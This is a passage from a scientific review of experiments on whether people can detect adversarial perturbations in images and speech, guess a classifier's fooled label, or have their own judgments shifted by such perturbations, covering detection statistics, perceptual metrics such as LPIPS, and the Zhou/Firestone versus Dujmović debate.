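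Zhao and colleagues stress that people missed 58% of the altered pictures even at the larger budget. But the false-alarm rate was only 2%, so sensitivity (d′) was about 1.85, well above the 1.18 of the students who flagged 67.9% of altered pictures in *Hide and Seek*. The participants could often tell the pictures apart but were reluctant to say "perturbed". With a cut-off midway between the distributions for altered and unaltered pictures, the same sensitivity would have made about 82% of their answers correct, compared with the 70% they achieved. The estimate of d′ is shaky because z changes fast near 0% and 100%. A false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 2% would lower d′ to 1.55.

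At 8/255, d′ was about 0.88. Participants did find these pictures harder, and even with the best cut-off they would have been correct only about 67% of the time.

### With the original in view

Alterations are much easier to notice when the original is there for comparison. In a third condition, Liu and colleagues showed students 20 originals, each beside a second picture, and asked whether the two looked identical. Students called 75.9% of the altered pairs different, and 5.2% of the identical pairs. The formula above gives a d′ of about 2.3, though comparing two pictures strictly requires a different formula. The median time for all 20 pairs was 91 seconds.

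How much the original helps depends on the kind of change. The attacks in the study ranged from faint noise to printed patches, colour filters and slight warping of the picture:

| Change | Flagged beside the original | Flagged alone, after reference pictures |
|---|---|---|
| noise from attacks on ordinary models | 62.0% | 49.4% |
| local patches | 92.7% | 89.0% |
| changes to the whole picture, such as filters and warping | 72.9% | about 50% |

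The effect is clearest with an Instagram-style colour filter, which students spotted in 98.6% of side-by-side pairs but flagged in only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures they saw alone. Many ordinary photographs look like the filtered ones, so even a strong filter can go unnoticed when the original isn't there for comparison. "Imperceptible" can therefore mean either that people can't see a difference from the original or that the picture looks normal by itself, and an attack can meet the second standard while failing the first.

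Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, made the comparison harder. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other picture for a second, and said whether the two were the same. The blank screen removed the flicker that would otherwise reveal a change. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, compared with 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, respectively. At the smallest limit, they did barely better than guessing.

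Three of the studies give results for a budget of exactly 8/255, and these results differ widely. The d′ for Laidlaw and colleagues is again approximate, because their task involved two pictures.

| Study | Task | Altered flagged | Unaltered flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | single bird photographs, each in five versions | over 80% | no number given | – |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | original and altered picture in turn, one second each | 39% | 4.1% | 1.46 |
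| Zhao and colleagues | single photographs, half of them altered | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

Some of the spread in results probably comes from differences in procedure, since people flag more pictures when most of the pictures are altered. The choice of photographs matters too. Liu and colleagues found that noise is easy to see against a blue sky or a white wall and much harder to see in a busy scene.

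Attacks with the same budget can also differ a lot in how visible they are. In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ten people each looked at 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, and 54%, 32% and 30% from the others. These figures are not detection rates, because all 40 pictures were altered and everyone had to pick half, which meant the four figures had to average 50%.

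### Graded ratings and a margin set in advance

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate photographs on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), which, unlike a yes-or-no answer, records how sure the participant was. Each person rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs. The altered ones came from six attacks that don't limit the size of the change to the image. Three of the attacks recolour the picture, and three rework it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacks' inventors had presented such changes as hard to notice.

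To show that an attack is imperceptible, researchers have to show that people rate altered and unaltered pictures the same. Ordinary significance tests can't show this, because they are designed to detect a difference, and a small or careless study can easily miss one that exists. Fazlija and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than some margin and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly place the difference within the margin. With this test, researchers can't call an attack imperceptible just because their study had too few participants to detect a difference.

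The margin was 0.2 points in either direction. Fazlija and colleagues derived it from how much the average rating of unaltered pictures varied in simulated samples from their first three experiments, so they had fixed it in advance only for the last three. In the end this hardly mattered:

| Attack | What it does | Unaltered, average | Altered, average | Gap | Success against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
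| SemAdv | shifts all hues and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | recolours regions from colour hints | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | recolours regions with colours typical of real scenes | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | alters the picture inside a diffusion model | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | samples pictures close in meaning to the original | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
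| ACA | searches among realistic pictures for one that fools the model | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove that people see a difference, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so all six would have failed with any reasonable margin.

The ratings of unaltered pictures also varied between experiments. In four of them the average was around 1, but it was only 0.59 for AdvPP and 0.72 for ACA. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19. When the altered pictures were harder to spot, people began to doubt the real ones. Ratings of altered pictures alone would not have shown this.

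Two features of the design probably made the attacks look more visible than they would elsewhere. Before the main task, participants had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, and 117 people failed, so the sample favoured people who are good at spotting edits. The attacks also targeted a robust ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than a standard model would. The last column of the table partly fits this explanation. NCF fooled the model most often and was the easiest to see, while AdvPP was the hardest to see and rarely worked. The other four attacks show no clear pattern.

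### Thresholds in directions that a model picks

All of these studies tested whatever pictures an attack produced. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, instead calculated which small changes to a photograph a model should be most and least sensitive to, and then measured how strong each change had to be before people could see it.

The calculation works on any layer of a network. Let f(x) be the list of responses that the layer gives to picture x, and let J be the table of derivatives that records how fast each response changes with each pixel. A small change of size α in direction u then moves the responses by a distance of

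α · √(uᵀ JᵀJ u)

If every response has the same amount of random noise, the matrix JᵀJ is the Fisher information matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in which the input can change, and the corresponding eigenvalue λ is the layer's squared sensitivity in that direction. For changes of equal size, the layer responds most along the eigenvector with the largest λ and least along the one with the smallest. These two eigenvectors are the eigen-distortions. The predicted threshold is the smallest amount of a distortion that an observer relying only on this layer's responses could reliably detect, and it is proportional to 1/√λ. If the two eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the observer should need ten times as much of the second distortion as of the first.

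People then saw the original photograph and a distorted version, for one second each and in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. This forced choice largely avoids the problem of false alarms, since one of the two is always distorted and nobody can score better by saying "altered" more often. The experimenters adjusted each distortion's strength over 120 trials and estimated the strength at which a person would choose correctly 75% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 in this kind of task.

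Each model predicts which distortion of a photograph people will notice least and which they will notice most. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of people's threshold for the first distortion to their threshold for the second, averaged over people and photographs. If people need ten times as much of the first distortion to notice it, the score is 2.3. If they notice both equally well, the score is 0, and the model's predictions are unrelated to what people see.

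Berardino and colleagues tested six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, with ten observers and six photographs. The early layers predicted human detection thresholds better than the deep ones. The changes that a layer responded to most were easier for people to see when the layer was deeper, but so, generally, were the changes it responded to least. People could therefore see changes that barely affected the deep layers.

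They also tested models fitted to human ratings of image quality, with 19 observers. One was a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters. Another had 12 parameters and imitated the early stages of the visual system, including the way neurons adapt to local brightness and contrast. The two did about equally well on ratings held back from the fitting, with correlations of 0.86 for the large network and 0.82 for the small model. On eigen-distortions, the small model did far better, and the large network did somewhat worse than even the early layers of VGG16. A model can thus agree with people on a fixed list of distortions, such as blur or compression, but disagree with them badly on distortions found by searching, such as adversarial examples.

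Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) extended the method to sets of models in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*. They look for a pair of distortions for which the models' predictions about which is easier to see differ as much as possible, instead of looking for one model's extremes. Measuring human thresholds for that pair would show which models come closest to people, with far fewer trials than testing each model separately. These measurements have not yet been made.

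### Distances that stand in for observers

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers want a formula that predicts what people will notice. The best-known candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It runs two pictures through an image network, rescales the responses so that no layer or position dominates, joins them into one list per picture, and takes the Euclidean distance between the lists. The pictures count as similar if the network responds to them similarly at every layer.

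Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distances with people's same-or-different judgments of image pairs for seven attacks, each at three strengths. The attacks included noise, small pixel shifts, recolouring and compression effects. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an attack's average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even with random network weights, LPIPS matched people's judgments better than the Euclidean distance between the images did.

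This correlation is between averages, though, with one point for each attack at each strength. It shows that LPIPS can help identify which kinds of attack are more visible, but it is much weaker evidence about single pictures. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures on single pictures, comparing each altered picture with its original. The measure that agreed with people most consistently rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3, and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero. Some measures that compare whole collections of pictures were badly wrong, and a combined score over eight measures ranked NCF, the attack that people spotted most easily, as the least visible.

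Part of the problem is that these formulas compare a picture with its original, which the viewer often doesn't have. In Liu and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between LPIPS and detection was 0.78 when students saw the original beside the altered picture, 0.64 when they had only reference pictures, and 0.59 when they had nothing to compare it with. The formulas correctly give colour-filtered pictures a large distance from the original, but a viewer who sees only the altered picture isn't judging that distance.

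LPIPS is also computed by a network, and an attacker can search for changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that stay within a set LPIPS distance. At the same limit of 0.5, people judged 9% of the image pairs from one attack to be different, and 27% of those from the other. The second attack may have made changes closer to the limit. Even so, a limit on LPIPS, like a limit on pixel values, does not determine how visible a change is.

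### Noticing a change without knowing what it means to the model

A participant who correctly says "altered" may have seen very little of what affects the model's output. Fazlija and colleagues describe the traces that the attacks left in their pictures, such as unnaturally smooth textures, damaged lettering and patches of garish colour. Any of these is enough to justify a rating of −2. But a viewer can't tell from them which wrong label the model gave, and no participant in these studies had to identify that label.

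Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would be a useful control. If people flag both equally often, they are reacting to graininess and not to anything specific to the attack. Berardino and colleagues used white noise as a baseline for their thresholds, but the yes-or-no studies report no such control, so the detection rates in those studies could come entirely from people noticing that a picture looks grainy.

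Results are easier to interpret when people fail to notice an alteration. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants could barely tell altered pairs from identical ones at 2/255, so people have little chance of working out the model's label from what they see at that level.

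## Experiments on whether people can guess the model's label

In eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess a model's answers for pictures that other researchers had made to fool classifiers. They concluded that people can anticipate a model's wrong answers better than most researchers had assumed. Others reanalysed the same data and rated people's ability much lower. Most of the dispute is about how to score the guesses and which pictures and foils to use.

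### The eight experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 new participants for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, except the last, for which they recruited 400. They excluded people who didn't finish or whose median response time was less than a second, though they report that the results hold with everyone included. The participant counts below are after exclusions.

The first four experiments used 48 patterned fooling images, which AlexNet labels as things like "pinwheel" or "bagel". In the first, 185 participants chose between AlexNet's label for an image and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time and preferred it on 45 of the 48 images. In the second, 181 participants chose between AlexNet's first and second choices. They preferred the first choice on 71% of the images.

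A third group, of 161 participants, saw all 48 labels at once and picked one for each picture. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% expected from random guessing. A fourth group, of 174, saw the same pictures and labels but was asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. These participants agreed with AlexNet about as often as the third group did. People who try to guess a machine's answer may therefore just pick the label that looks best to them, without reasoning about machines.

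The fifth experiment used eight pictures that look like television static. All eight stayed on the screen while 167 participants saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and clicked on the picture that matched best. Participants agreed with the model 29% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%.

The last three experiments used altered versions of recognisable things:

- **Digits.** 164 participants saw 100 handwritten digits, altered with the attack of Papernot and colleagues, and said which other digit the model had seen. The attack had changed as many as 14% of the pixels.
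- **Local patches.** 195 participants saw 22 photographs with a small square of noise in one corner, covering about 2% of the picture. The noise made a network label a daisy "jaguar", for example. Participants chose between the network's label and a random foil, with photographs of both classes to help them.
- **3D objects.** 368 participants saw computer renderings of objects such as an orange or a turtle, with a surface texture that makes a network give the wrong label from several angles. They saw three views of each object and again chose between two labels, with photographs.

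In each of the eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants scored above chance. Zhou and Firestone relied mainly on these percentages and reported average agreement only for the first experiment.

### What a blindfolded participant would score

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) examines how the rule for counting participants as above chance works when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses on all 48 pictures will match the model once on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. The rule also counted half of the people with exactly one match.

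Suppose that a blindfolded participant picks a label at random for each picture:

- The chance of no match is (47/48)⁴⁸, or 0.364.
- The chance of exactly one match is 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷, or 0.372.
- The chance of two or more matches is what remains, 0.264.

Under this rule, 0.264 + 0.372/2, or 45%, of participants who guessed without seeing the pictures would therefore count as agreeing with the model. In the two 48-label tasks, 88% and 90% of participants did, so people were clearly doing more than guessing. But 2 matches count the same as 48 under the rule, and none of the 335 participants in these tasks matched the model on as many as half of the pictures.

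Firestone defended the rule in a published review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, with an analogy to dieting. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, nobody can say that the diet is totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small. Firestone also pointed out that a baseline of 45% makes a result of 88% slightly more impressive than the 50% a reader might assume. Both points are right, but they concern whether people do better than chance. Anyone who wants to know how much better needs the average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated for every experiment. The last column of the table converts it to a common scale by asking what share of the answers people would have to know if they guessed the rest:

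(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Task | Above-chance participants | Average agreement | Chance | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patterns, random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| patterns, model's second choice as foil | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
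| television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| local patches, random foil | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects, random foil | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The first and third rows use the same pictures. If people knew AlexNet's label for 48% of them and guessed on the rest, they should have scored about 49% when choosing among 48 labels, but they scored 10%. The task itself may explain part of the gap. Firestone described it as deliberately taxing, and participants often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read every label.

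Elimination can explain much of the gap too. Someone who could always narrow the 48 labels down to ten, including the model's, but had to guess among those ten would score 10% with all 48 labels. Against one random foil, the same person would score about 90%, because the foil would usually be one of the 38 labels already ruled out. A good score with two options therefore requires only a rough idea of what the picture resembles. The participants scored 74%, so they were worse at eliminating labels than this hypothetical person.

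The digit result has another weakness. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) reports that participants tended to answer "8" whatever label the model had given. An 8 has strokes over most of the picture, so stray bright pixels may make any digit look slightly more like an 8. This tendency can't explain the whole result, since always answering "8" would score about 11% if the model gave each wrong label equally often. But people could do little more than tell that the digit had become busier.

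The same post reports how many participants individually beat chance by a statistically reliable margin, which took about 32 matches out of 48. In the test with AlexNet's second choice as the foil, 91% of participants scored above chance, but only 31% did so reliably. Guessing would get only one or two people in a hundred to that score, so the ability is real, but in most participants it was too weak to detect individually.

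With the static pictures, the post's figure fell to 8%. This is weak evidence, because each participant gave only eight answers and had to get at least five right to pass the stricter test the post used there.

The static experiment also seemed to show that people improve with practice. The trend line in the blog post rises from about 23% correct on the first trial to 35% on the eighth, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that training might help people anticipate models. The post offers another explanation. All eight pictures stayed in view, so participants could rule out those they had already used. This makes later trials easier for someone who knows a few of the answers, although it doesn't help someone who guesses blindly, since each guess still has one chance in eight of being right. The rise is therefore poor evidence of learning, but accuracy was already almost twice the chance level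 on the first trial, when participants had no pictures to rule out.

### Pictures and foils

Average agreement hides large differences between pictures. In the 48-label tasks, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. Only one picture, "chainlink fence", got AlexNet's label from most participants, and it does look like a chain-link fence. In the "What is this?" version, answers clearly peaked at AlexNet's label for only eight pictures. For the rest, answers were usually spread over many labels, and AlexNet's label came tenth in popularity on average.

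With a random foil, agreement was much more widespread. Firestone noted in the review that it was reliably above chance for more than 85% of the pictures. One would expect this if most of the patterns have some feature, such as a colour or a curve, that fits the model's label and also fits many others.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the foils. They took ten of the 48 pictures and gave participants four labels for each. For 100 participants, they drew the three foils at random from the original labels. For another 100, they picked foils that shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, the network labels a picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the second group's foils for it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include a bright curve.

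People agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% with similar-looking ones. Guessing would give 25% in both cases. On the table's scale, which corrects for guessing, people knew 33% of the answers with random foils and 5% with similar-looking ones. The network labelled the same pictures with more than 99% confidence, although all the similar-looking labels were among the 1,000 it could choose from.

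Zhou and Firestone tried to make the foils harder by using AlexNet's second choice. Dujmović and colleagues replied that a network with 99% confidence in its first choice has almost none left for the second, so the second choice need not be a label that people find tempting. Firestone objected that people had picked Dujmović and colleagues' own foils because they fit the picture, so other people naturally agreed with them. Firestone added that the original claim was never that people would rank the model's label first among 1,000.

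The objection is a good one if the question is whether the picture resembles its label at all. But the lighter and the table lamp matter to anyone trying to work out what the model detected, because a person who can't rule them out doesn't know why the network labeled the picture "volcano". That person would presumably be no better at predicting its label for another orange curve.

Agreement depends on the choice of picture as much as on the choice of foil. Nguyen and colleagues had published five fooling images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed the most similar pictures to one group of 100 people and the least similar to another, with random foils. Agreement with the network's label was far above chance for the most similar pictures and well below chance for the least similar, which means people actively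 avoided the label for the second set. The network was equally confident about both sets. If it labelled all five penguin pictures using one human-like concept of a penguin, people should have agreed with it about equally often on each.

Firestone argued that anyone who looks for undecipherable pictures will find some, and that the original experiments had used the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues printed in their paper, without choosing among them. Zhou and Firestone therefore did not bias the selection themselves, though the pictures printed in a paper are not a random sample either. Choosing the extremes shows how much agreement can vary between pictures that the model treats alike, but not what agreement would be on a typical picture.

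### Pictures on which people do no better than chance

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether any common method of making fooling images produces images whose labels people cannot guess. They compared four sets from the original work by Nguyen and colleagues, which were patterns and static made for a network that recognises photographs and for one that recognises handwritten digits. The 198 participants chose among ten labels. They agreed with the photograph network's label about 26% of the time. Agreement with the digit network was barely above the 10% expected by chance for its patterns, and indistinguishable from chance for its static.

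An earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), reports how much agreement varied between pictures for three of these kinds. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59% for patterns made for the photograph network, and from 3% to 53% for static. People also reported much less confidence in their answers than the networks' 99.6%.

Some of the low scores may not be due to vision. Firestone suspected that participants didn't know the name "lesser panda", which was one of the labels. The picture has a red patch in the middle, and ImageNet also lists the animal under the more familiar name "red panda".

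People failed most clearly on static that Dujmović and colleagues generated. The researchers started with random pixels and followed a network's gradient until its confidence in a chosen class passed 99%. They then showed 200 participants three of these pictures beside five real photographs of a class and asked which picture the network had assigned to that class. Participants did no better than chance, one in three, with either AlexNet or ResNet-18, and no individual picture drew correct answers reliably more often than chance.

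The static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment came from an evolutionary search, and it often contains a faint object near the centre. The two kinds of static look much alike at a glance, but people can make something out in only one of them, so the method used to make a picture can matter more than its appearance.

Firestone accepted this result as a real contribution but suggested a different explanation, that the pattern may be too fine for the eye to see. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason people and models disagree in general. The same evolutionary algorithm produced some pictures whose labels people could guess and others whose labels they couldn't, and some other attacks change colours or turn an object around, which anyone can see. These replies are convincing for the patterned pictures and for visible attacks, but they don't settle the matter for gradient-made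 static. Nobody has tested whether people would guess the labels of such static better if it were blurred, enlarged or given more contrast.

The fifth experiment by Dujmović and colleagues used pictures that fool many networks at once. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to judge that an attack's pictures resemble the target class if the noise is visible, the attack works across models, and the attacked model is about as accurate as people on a wide range of pictures. The digit network fails the third condition because it handles only digits, and static made for one network may fail the second, so neither result refutes the conjecture.

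Dujmović and colleagues took 10,000 evolved pictures and selected 20 that at least nine out of ten well-known networks put in the same class. As before, one group of 100 people had random foils and another group had similar-looking ones. Agreement with the networks was well above chance with random foils and slightly below chance with similar ones, much like the results for pictures that fooled a single network.

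This test is hard for people, partly by design. The first author had removed pictures that looked like their class. The researchers also chose the foils using 20 people's written descriptions of what each picture looked like to them, so the wrong answers were close to what people would say unprompted. They also selected the pictures for high agreement among networks. But the experiment does show that nine networks can agree on a label for a picture while people prefer three other labels.

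### What each side can still claim

Zhou and Firestone correctly disputed the statement by Nguyen and colleagues that their pictures were "completely unrecognizable" to people. Average agreement was above chance in all eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, including the one with static, and according to Firestone's review, Nguyen later wrote to say that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Zhou and Firestone also claim "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" between the features people and networks use. The evidence supports this if the similarity can be as loose as both associating orange curves with volcanoes.

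Dujmović and colleagues' data show that the agreement is modest, varies greatly between images, and nearly disappears when the foils share the obvious features. The data give weaker support to their further conclusion that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. The reviewers had asked how well two networks would agree if they were trained on entirely separate sets of images, but all ten networks in the fifth experiment were trained on ImageNet. If networks trained on separate sets also disagreed about each other's fooling images, disagreement with people would be weaker evidence of a fundamental difference.

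Both sides think that participants make educated guesses from visible features and the labels on offer. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. The low scores with 48 labels or similar-looking foils are more relevant to someone supervising a model, who won't have a short list of its possible mistakes.

### Speech that people cannot transcribe

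Forced-choice tests may overstate what people can perceive, but open questions can understate it. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) showed the latter with adversarial speech, which a speech-recognition program transcribes as a command but which sounds like noise to people. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported that 0% of listeners understood such audio, because none could transcribe it.

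Lepori and Firestone used the same method, which targets an older recogniser called CMU Sphinx. The attacker's program splits a sentence into phonemes (the basic sounds of speech), finds the acoustic features that Sphinx associates with each, and searches for audio that produces those features. It also keeps each phoneme as short as possible, which distorts the audio further. Lepori and Firestone first confirmed that people couldn't transcribe the clips. Participants who heard each clip once got 0.6% right, and those who could replay it got none, compared with 97% and 99% for ordinary synthetic speech.

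They then ran five forced-choice experiments, each with two possible answers and 100 new participants before exclusions:

| Task | Correct (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| say whether a single clip is speech or not | 62.2% |
| choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| the same, but with the two words shown only after the clip has played | 67.8% |
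| solve an addition or subtraction problem | 64.6% |

In the second task, listeners called 63.0% of the forward clips and 38.5% of the backward clips speech. That gives a d′ of about 0.62, which is lower than for most altered pictures in detection studies but well above zero. Listeners could do either of the first two tasks without understanding words, because natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing a clip backward reverses this pattern.

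The missing-word tasks require some understanding, because a listener who hears "It is no use crying over spilled" has to catch at least a word or two to choose "milk" over "medicine". Seeing the two options might help someone hear the phrase on a second listen, so the fourth experiment hid them until the clip had ended. When participants answered after a single play, they were still right 69.8% of the time. However, the phrases were the 20 that earlier listeners had most easily identified as speech, so scores on both tasks are probably higher than they would be for typical clips.

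In the arithmetic task, someone who hears only the word "minus" might favour the smaller answer. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at problems where this strategy gives the wrong answer, such as "nine minus zero" with 9 and 4 as the options. Participants got 67.8% of these right. They must have fully or almost fully understood some of the problems, but not most. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, their overall score of 64.6% means they knew it for about 29% of the problems.

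The gap between 0% and 29% comes largely from how many answers each task allows. Transcription allows any English sentence, while the arithmetic task allows only ten digits and two operations. A person who suspects an attack on a phone faces a task somewhere in between, because phone commands use a limited vocabulary. For some purposes, the person would only need to notice that the noise is speech.

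Adversarial speech is an easier case for people than most fooling images because the clip is built from the sounds of a real sentence. A listener who understands it has recognized that sentence, whereas someone who guesses "volcano" for an orange curve has only guessed the model's mistake. Lepori and Firestone acknowledge that such speech would not count as adversarial under some definitions. They also expect people to fail completely with other audio attacks, such as those that use frequencies too high to hear.

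### Averaging perturbations over many models

Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail on the faint perturbations that cover the whole picture. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked whether such perturbations contain anything that people could recognise if it were easier to see. They suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable shape, obscured by noise that differs between networks.

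They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and used each one to attack 270 networks. For every network, they made ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise and computed a perturbation for each copy. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into one. If the noise in the perturbations is independent between networks, averaging over 270 networks shrinks it by a factor of about 16 (the square root of 270), while what the perturbations share remains.

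The averaged perturbations, rescaled to be visible, show outlines such as a shark or a frog. Menn and colleagues divided the 200 perturbations into four sets and asked twelve participants per set to choose the best label from the 20 classes. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This is by far the best score in any of these experiments, but the correct response was the class of the original photograph, not the label the networks gave after the attack. The attack was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the networks away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. In one example, a perturbation that looks like a frog changed the label of a tree frog to "African chameleon". Someone who sees the frog has recognised the class that the attack weakens, but has no way to tell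 that the network will now answer "chameleon".

Menn and colleagues call this weakening the masking effect. The perturbation resembles a photographic negative of the object's important features, so adding it lowers their contrast. The recognisable part of the perturbation also causes much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Changes of 0.02 per pixel value (about 5/255) inside the object's outline only reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%. Changes of the same size in the background only reduced it to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered the larger area.

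Averaging seems to be essential, though the evidence comes from a network. Menn and colleagues lacked the resources to test people on perturbations from a single model, so they used VGG-16 instead. VGG-16 identified the original class for 5.5% of the single-model perturbations, about chance, and for 56% of the averaged ones made with the same attack. This fits the idea that each network adds its own irrelevant traces, which cancel in the average, but it doesn't show whether those traces come from superposition.

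For targeted attacks, the evidence consists of examples from Menn and colleagues, who did not ask participants to name the target class in any of them. A perturbation from "hen" to "cock", averaged across networks, enlarges and reddens the bird's crest, and one from "Siamese cat" to "tiger" turns the fur orange and strengthens the stripes. Menn and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes because there are only a few natural ways to turn a hen into a cock, whereas different networks turn a car into a snake in different ways, so the changes tend to cancel when averaged.

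## Experiments on whether adversarial changes shift people's own judgments

People who are asked to guess a machine's label know that there is something to guess. To test whether a perturbation changes how a picture looks to people, an experimenter has to ask about the picture itself, and people then nearly always answer based on the visible object. If they have time to look, they call a photograph of a cat a cat even when it carries a perturbation towards "dog", so an ordinary naming task can miss a weak influence completely.

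### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues made the task hard enough for people to make mistakes by showing each photograph only briefly before covering it with a series of scrambled patterns. The 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to classify each photograph, and each session used one pair of classes, either cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The brief exposure also leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, which should make it work more like the attacked networks, where signals only run forwards.

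The researchers could not compute a gradient for a human brain, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack could not use details the eye never picks up. The resulting pictures fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

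People might make mistakes on these pictures only because changes of 32/255 make a photograph harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed's group turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same upright photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture, but its details no longer line up with features such as a cat's ears or eyes. Flipped perturbations changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

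Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. The same data appear as the first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about brief viewing. The effect did not appear in everyone. Counting each participant once per pair of classes, 61 of 91 were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones.

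The flipped control does not fully account for damage to the image. An upright perturbation may obscure parts that help identify the animal, such as a cat's muzzle, while the flipped one falls on the carpet. Veerabadran and colleagues found signs of this when they let 50 new participants look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked. The error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Some of the extra errors in brief viewing may therefore come from this damage rather than from resemblance to the other animal.

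The trials with two wrong answers, such as an aeroplane that people had to call a cat or a dog, avoid this problem. Elsayed and colleagues found that people in these trials chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time. This held for all three pairs of classes, most strongly for spiders and snakes, though these trials used a slightly larger budget of 40/255. The preference was statistically reliable in the fastest third of answers but not the slowest third.

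Elsayed's group says that the altered pictures generally keep their original class for a viewer with unlimited time. Their evidence is mostly their own inspection, plus an email survey of 13 participants. They suggest that feedback in the brain may protect people once they have time to look. Alternatively, they suggest, people may remain just as vulnerable, but attacks on networks without feedback may fail to find the changes that would fool a viewer with more time.

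### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

To measure the influence of perturbations without time pressure, Veerabadran and colleagues let participants look at two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette. Since the visible object favours neither answer, even a weak influence from the perturbations can change which version a participant chooses.

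The perturbations came from six standard networks and changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. The researchers computed them under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale so that the effect would not depend on a participant's screen or where they sat. They recruited about 100 people online for each target class or pair of classes. Each person answered 96 real questions, plus eight with an obvious answer to catch people who were not paying attention.

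The three tests differed in which versions appeared together:

| Versions on the screen | Participants | Average bias | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | one version may just look sharper |
| another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | one version may look more distorted |
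| another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | the question is odd when neither version shows a cat |

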